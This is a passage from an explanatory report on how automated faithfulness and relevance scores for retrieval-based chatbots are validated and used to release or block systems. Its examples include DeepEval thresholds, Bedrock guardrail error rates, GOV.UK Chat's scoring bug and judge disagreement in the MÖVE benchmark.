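A team can also use its labels to combine metrics. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, December 2025) fits a model that predicts human scores from judge verdicts, ROUGE, BERTScore, exact matching and comparisons of graphs extracted from the texts. It uses about 100 human judgments for each type of task. The table shows correlations with the human scores.

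| Task | Best single metric | Fused metric |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Questions with long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about conversations | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of conversations | 0.578 | 0.581 |

Only the gain on long answers is large, and it is uncertain. Malin and colleagues measured the fused metric on held-out answers, but their figures for the single metrics are identical to those for the full set, so the fused and single metrics seem to have been tested on different answers. If they held out 20 of the 100 answers, the confidence interval around 0.795 would run from about 0.54 to 0.92. The graph comparisons received the largest weight in three of the four tasks although their own correlations were weak, which may indicate overfitting.

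The fused score also measures something different from Ragas faithfulness. For questions, the raters judged whether an answer matched a reference answer, and most of the combined metrics also need a reference answer.

A fused score could still serve as the judge in PPI, since a higher ρ² reduces the number of labels needed. The team would have to fit the weights on one set of labels and compute the correction on another, because a score fitted to the labelled answers will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. ARES instead uses the same labelled set both to decide when to stop training its judges and to correct their scores, although choosing a stopping point leaves less room for overfitting than fitting weights does.

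## How the scores enter decisions to release or block a system

Developers use library scores to monitor a running system, to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, and to block individual answers before users see them. Monitoring needs a consistent scale, so that a drop in the score means the system got worse. A release decision needs scores that aren't systematically too high or too low, because the team compares them with a fixed threshold. Blocking needs correct verdicts on individual answers, and using human labels to correct an average score doesn't provide them.

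### Pass marks without evidence

Like a software test, DeepEval passes or fails an answer by comparing each score with a threshold. The default threshold for faithfulness is 0.5, so an answer passes even if half its claims contradict the retrieved passages. DeepEval's documentation doesn't explain why the default is 0.5 or compare it with human ratings, and its code example uses 0.7. Developers can also turn the threshold off and record only the score.

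Other companies' examples use different thresholds. MLflow, an open-source platform for AI development, shows DeepEval's metrics with thresholds of 0.7 for answer relevancy and 0.8 for faithfulness. *Understanding evals*, part of the documentation for the chatbot builder Chipp, uses 70% for every metric and recommends running all four of its metrics before launch. A test case passes only if all four scores reach 70%, which Chipp describes as strict. This rule can reject many good answers. If each metric independently passes 90% of them, only about 66% pass all four. The 70% threshold may still let invented facts through. If Chipp computes faithfulness as the share of claims that are supported, an answer with three invented claims out of ten scores 70% and passes that metric.

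The data company Databricks offers Ragas metrics for monitoring. Its *RAGAS scorers* page shows how to run faithfulness and context precision on traces, which are stored records of what a system retrieved and answered. The page lists 30 scorers, each with a one-line description, and its example names the judge model, but it gives no thresholds and no data on agreement with people. A team that only watches for changes needs less evidence than one that sets a pass mark, provided it keeps the same judge model.

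ValidMind sells software for model validation, the formal checks that banks and other regulated companies run on their models. ValidMind's *ResponseRelevancy* presents the Ragas answer relevancy metric as one of the company's tests. It gives the formula but no evidence that the score agrees with human judgment. It states that the metric uses the retrieved passages, but they do not appear in the formula. A bank could therefore include this score in a validation report without anyone having checked that it measures relevance.

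The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the same metric in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. According to the entry, a high score shows that a response fully addresses the question. The original evidence supports a weaker claim, because Ragas failed to score the more relevant answer higher in 22% of the WikiEval pairs. The entry also omits the rule that gives "I don't know" a zero, which matters in a catalogue about trustworthiness. It does report the project's 7,100 GitHub stars, a sign of popularity. The OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the tools, so a listing is not evidence of validity.

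### A filter that blocks 135 answers

Amazon Bedrock has a filter that scores answers while users wait, checking whether each answer is grounded in a source text and relevant to the user's question. The filter returns a score between 0 and 1, the threshold, and an action, either "BLOCKED" or "NONE" (AWS, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*).

AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* explains that when the thresholds for grounding and relevance are both 0.6, the filter treats any answer that scores lower on either as a hallucination and blocks it. The label is too broad, because a true answer to the wrong question is irrelevant but not a hallucination. The post's example sets the grounding threshold at 0.85 and the relevance threshold at 0.5. The post suggests a high threshold for customer-facing applications in finance and recommends trying different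 source texts and prompts in Amazon's console. These trials show a developer how the filter reacts, but measuring its error rates requires answers that people have labelled.

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists summarization, paraphrasing and question answering as supported uses of the filter. Only the Standard version also supports conversation, so a company that runs a chatbot with the Classic version is relying on scores outside their intended use.

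To see what a threshold does, suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unfaithful. At the chosen threshold, the metric catches 80% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faithful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If the system blocks every flagged answer, the share of unfaithful answers that users see falls from 5% to 1.2%, but 70% of the blocked answers are faithful. The system blocks 95 faithful answers for every 40 unfaithful ones, so blocking is worthwhile only if showing an unfaithful answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as withholding a faithful one. A medical assistant that passes blocked questions to a nurse easily meets that condition, but a shop's assistant that leaves customers without an answer might not.

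Raising the threshold blocks more answers, both faithful and unfaithful. Suppose a higher threshold catches 90% of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 20% of the faithful ones. The filter then blocks five more unfaithful answers and 95 more faithful ones, or 19 faithful answers for each additional unfaithful one. This tradeoff may still be right for a bank, but the bank needs to know both error rates to decide.

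The filter also becomes less useful as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are unfaithful, the original threshold catches 8 of them and blocks 99 good answers. The filter is then worth using only if a bad answer does more than 12 times as much harm as withholding a good one. A team that picked its threshold for an early version should check it again after each large improvement.

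With the same error rates, the metric flags 13.5% of the answers, although only 5% are unfaithful, and it would flag 10% of the answers from a perfect system. If the team releases a system only when the metric flags no more than 5% of its answers, the team will keep blocking systems that are good enough. The error-rate correction that Lee and colleagues recommend would recover the true 5% from the 13.5%.

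The metric is useful for monitoring even without correction. A reviewer who reads the 135 flagged answers finds 40 bad ones, whereas 135 randomly chosen answers would contain about seven.

These results assume 80% sensitivity, but measured sensitivity can be far lower. Rehman and colleagues' version of Ragas faithfulness detected only 24% of unsupported claims. At that rate, a filter would let 38 of the 50 unfaithful answers through.

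### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published unusually detailed information about GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot that answers questions on subjects such as passports and benefits. The chatbot is a RAG system. Its prompt instructs the model to use only GOV.UK content and ignore what it learned in training, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

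Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes three uses of automated checks: judge models help test each change, a guardrail checks answers after the model has written them, and live monitoring flags possible problems for people to review. Experts also read conversation logs. The post lists six quality criteria, the first of which is groundedness, meaning that answers strictly follow the retrieved content. It gives no thresholds for any of the criteria, and neither does the description of *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the team's tool for comparing the chatbot's output with expected output.

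In January 2026, the team added a faithfulness score to the project's public code. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025) describes the score as following DeepEval, which counts claims as faithful even if the retrieved content doesn't mention them. This rule is a poor match for the groundedness criterion, which requires answers to strictly follow that content. If the model adds a fee from its training data, the answer fails the criterion, but its faithfulness score stays the same.

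The developer's own example shows how misleading the score can be. The chatbot explained how to apply for a passport, and the judge model extracted ten claims from its answer. It marked none of them as supported because the metric had received no sources. The score was still 1, with the explanation that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context".

A reviewer asked before the merge whether an empty list of facts was a concern. chaecramb replied that DeepEval behaves the same way, and changed the code to return 1.0 immediately when the list was empty. After the merge, another developer found that the sources were missing because of a bug that made the command look for them in a database where it had never saved them. A different question also scored 1.0 with the sources included, so the developers could not tell from the score alone whether the check was working. Under the Ragas rule,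 the passport answer would have scored 0, and the developers would probably have noticed the bug at once.

The bug was in a command that developers run by hand, not in the chatbot, and the public record does not show that any release depended on this score. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the team's headline figure, a rise in accuracy from 76% to 90%, as assessed by subject experts and automated tools together. Readers can't tell how much of the 90% comes from each.

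Serious errors remain even at 90% accuracy. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* recounts a report in The Times in which a user asked a chatbot how a £1,000 rise in an income of £99,000 would affect eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot reportedly answered that the person would remain eligible. Eligibility depends on expected adjusted net income, which the question did not give. A faithfulness metric could have caught the error if the retrieved page had explained this, but DeepEval's default rule would have let the answer pass if the system had failed to retrieve that page.

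A smaller project used faithfulness more cautiously. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) describes a chatbot that answers questions about assessing the impact of policy proposals. Its developers debated whether to include faithfulness and kept it to see whether the chatbot used the retrieved text or general knowledge. They also compared the chatbot's answers with reference answers. The exact score matters less when developers use it to diagnose a problem than when they use it to pass or fail a system.

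### Law, finance and health

It is hard to find a published case from law, finance or health that names a metric, its threshold and the error rates behind that threshold. In law, the consultancy Caylent describes trying two ways to score groundedness in a client's chatbot, Bedrock's built-in filter and a custom judge based on Claude. It also stresses that ground truth, meaning answers known to be right, is important for measuring quality.

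At the finance company Chime, compliance staff used to explain the rules at the start of a project and approve or block the result at the end. They now help write the evaluations, according to *Production is the New Prototype*, the consultancy 8th Light's notes from a 2026 conference. This should make the tests more likely to cover what the rules require, which Jacobs and Wallach call content evidence. Someone still has to check whether the judge model applies the rules as the compliance staff would.

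The same notes describe a system at the taxi company Lyft that performed poorly after release because its developers had tested it with simulated users who were patient and gave detailed replies. Real riders were impatient and answered in a word or two. Even a valid metric would not have prevented this, because a pass mark applies only to the questions in the test set.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used judge models to evaluate medical text. Only one study had reached production, and four were prototypes. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the other 36 had a median of three. None tested whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time, although a new version of a judge model can change which outputs pass.

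### Nobody counts the decisions

No one knows how many safety decisions rely on weakly validated scores. Counting them would require a list of release and blocking decisions, the metric and threshold used for each, and a record of whether anyone had compared the scores with human labels. Surveys cover which evaluation methods teams use, and reviews cover how often researchers check judge models, but neither covers actual decisions.

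The largest survey is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, with 1,340 responses from late 2025. LangChain sells evaluation tools, and anyone could respond, so the results may not represent the industry. Of the respondents, 52.4% tested their systems offline on fixed test sets and 37.3% evaluated them in use. Among those who evaluated, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used judge models. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did not evaluate them at all, so they had no scores to validate.

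Teams with deployed systems seem to rely on people more than on judge models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people checking outputs and 52% used judge models. With so few respondents, the 52% has a confidence interval from about 35% to 68%. About 39% used both, so roughly four respondents used a judge model without human checks.

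Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and all of those that used judge models combined them with human review. In two cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score. The team sent low-scoring responses to experts, and people checked a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One of these systems helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. In this design, a wrong score usually wastes some of an expert's time, and the random sample may reveal bad responses that the judge scored highly.

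van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Thirteen described some kind of automated test, but only three actively used judge models, one of them to check whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the retrieved information. Another practitioner rejected judge models as a "black box". The interviews date from early 2025, so judge models may be more common now.

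Scores can also influence decisions without a formal threshold. One interviewed practitioner chose a single number for reporting because other people in the organisation could follow it, even without knowing how it was calculated. Others used evaluations to argue for continued funding or to meet legal requirements. A survey limited to pass marks would miss this influence.

The only large count of how often judge models are validated covers research papers. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of papers using judge models rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. About a third of the 2025 papers that used a judge compared it with human ratings, or 16% of all papers that year. Over the whole period, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge did so (37%).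 These figures are approximate, since people who checked 90 papers agreed with the extraction in 89% of cases.

In 179 papers, researchers used both a judge model and human raters but did not compare their ratings. In about three quarters of these papers, the judge and the humans rated at least one of the same qualities, so the researchers already had the data to compare them.

Checking a judge against people on one quality also gives little evidence of how well it agrees with them on others. In the papers that Yang and colleagues examined by hand, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a medical study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion. Chen (2026),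 in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed studies up to February 2026 and often found moderate to strong agreement where researchers had checked it, but that finding can't be extended to studies where they had not.

The evidence indicates that judge models are common, that published validation is the exception, and that people also check the output of most of the deployed systems in these small samples. The 37% does not imply that 63% of release decisions rest on unvalidated scores, because companies may check their judges more or less often than researchers do. They may check more often because their customers would notice errors, or less often because no reviewer asks them to.

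### MÖVE and the choice of a model

Scores also help organisations choose which model to deploy. MÖVE is a benchmark for the German public sector from the Bundesdruckerei, which prints Germany's passports. It ranks 39 models on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions, and uses GPT-4o mini as the judge for several metrics, including faithfulness. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) also tested how far the rankings depend on the choice of judge.

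Three judge models scored the same 200 outputs for each metric. Agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for faithfulness. Only factual correctness on question answering, at 0.68, exceeded 0.67, the usual minimum for acceptable reliability. On faithfulness, the outputs averaged 0.823 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 0.898 with Mistral Large 3. A team with a pass mark of 0.85 would reject the average output if it used GPT-4o mini and accept it if it used Mistral Large 3.

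Changing the pass mark to suit each judge would not solve this, because the judges also ranked the outputs differently, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.55. GPT-4o mini marked answers down unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that a reader could infer. Scores varied much less between repeated runs of the same judge than between different judges, so a team that tests its metric only by running it twice would underestimate the uncertainty.

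Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers. In question answering, the top model's score was statistically indistinguishable from those of 15 others. A public agency can therefore choose among these 16 models by energy use or transparency without losing measurable quality. But the margins of error behind the tiers do not account for the choice of judge. The test also compares the judges only with each other, so it does not show which one is closest to human judgment.

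The same paper makes a good case for using such scores anyway. Without judge models, qualities like faithfulness would go unmeasured or require expensive human ratings, and people disagree about them too, with alphas typically between 0.4 and 0.7. In the authors' experience, German agencies otherwise often choose models by media coverage or country of origin, and a rough tier is a better basis than either. The point about human disagreement is weaker, because Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that clearer instructions and labels can reduce such disagreement.

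### When an imperfect score beats none

A weak metric can still help a team find bad answers, as long as it flags a larger share of bad answers than of good ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, the flagged ones are about six times as likely to be bad as randomly chosen ones. A metric that flagged only 24% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones would also help, because about one in five flagged answers would be bad, compared with one in twenty of all answers.

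This advantage disappears if the score moves in the wrong direction. DeepEval's default faithfulness can rise when retrieval fails, and Ragas answer relevancy penalizes answers such as "I don't know". A team that picks the version with the highest score could then release a worse system than it would have chosen by reading 20 answers. The team can test for this with little work by removing the retrieved passages, or adding questions the documents can't answer, and checking that the score responds as it should.

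The score must also not replace human review. If the team in the example reads only flagged answers, it never sees the ten bad answers that passed. It could also read a random sample of passed answers, as the two interviewed teams do. With a sample of 100, reviewers would read 235 answers instead of 1,000 and have a 71% chance of finding at least one bad answer that passed. If the system gives 1,000 answers a week, ten weekly samples would contain about twelve such answers, enough for a rough estimate of the metric's sensitivity.

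How much of this checking is worthwhile depends on the harm an error can do. One practitioner whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed wanted evaluation to be "proportional to what is at stake". Another, who works on software that transcribes clinical conversations, pointed out that one wrong word can invalidate a whole report. A long report with one such error can still get a high faithfulness score, so a clinician has to read it before anyone acts on it.
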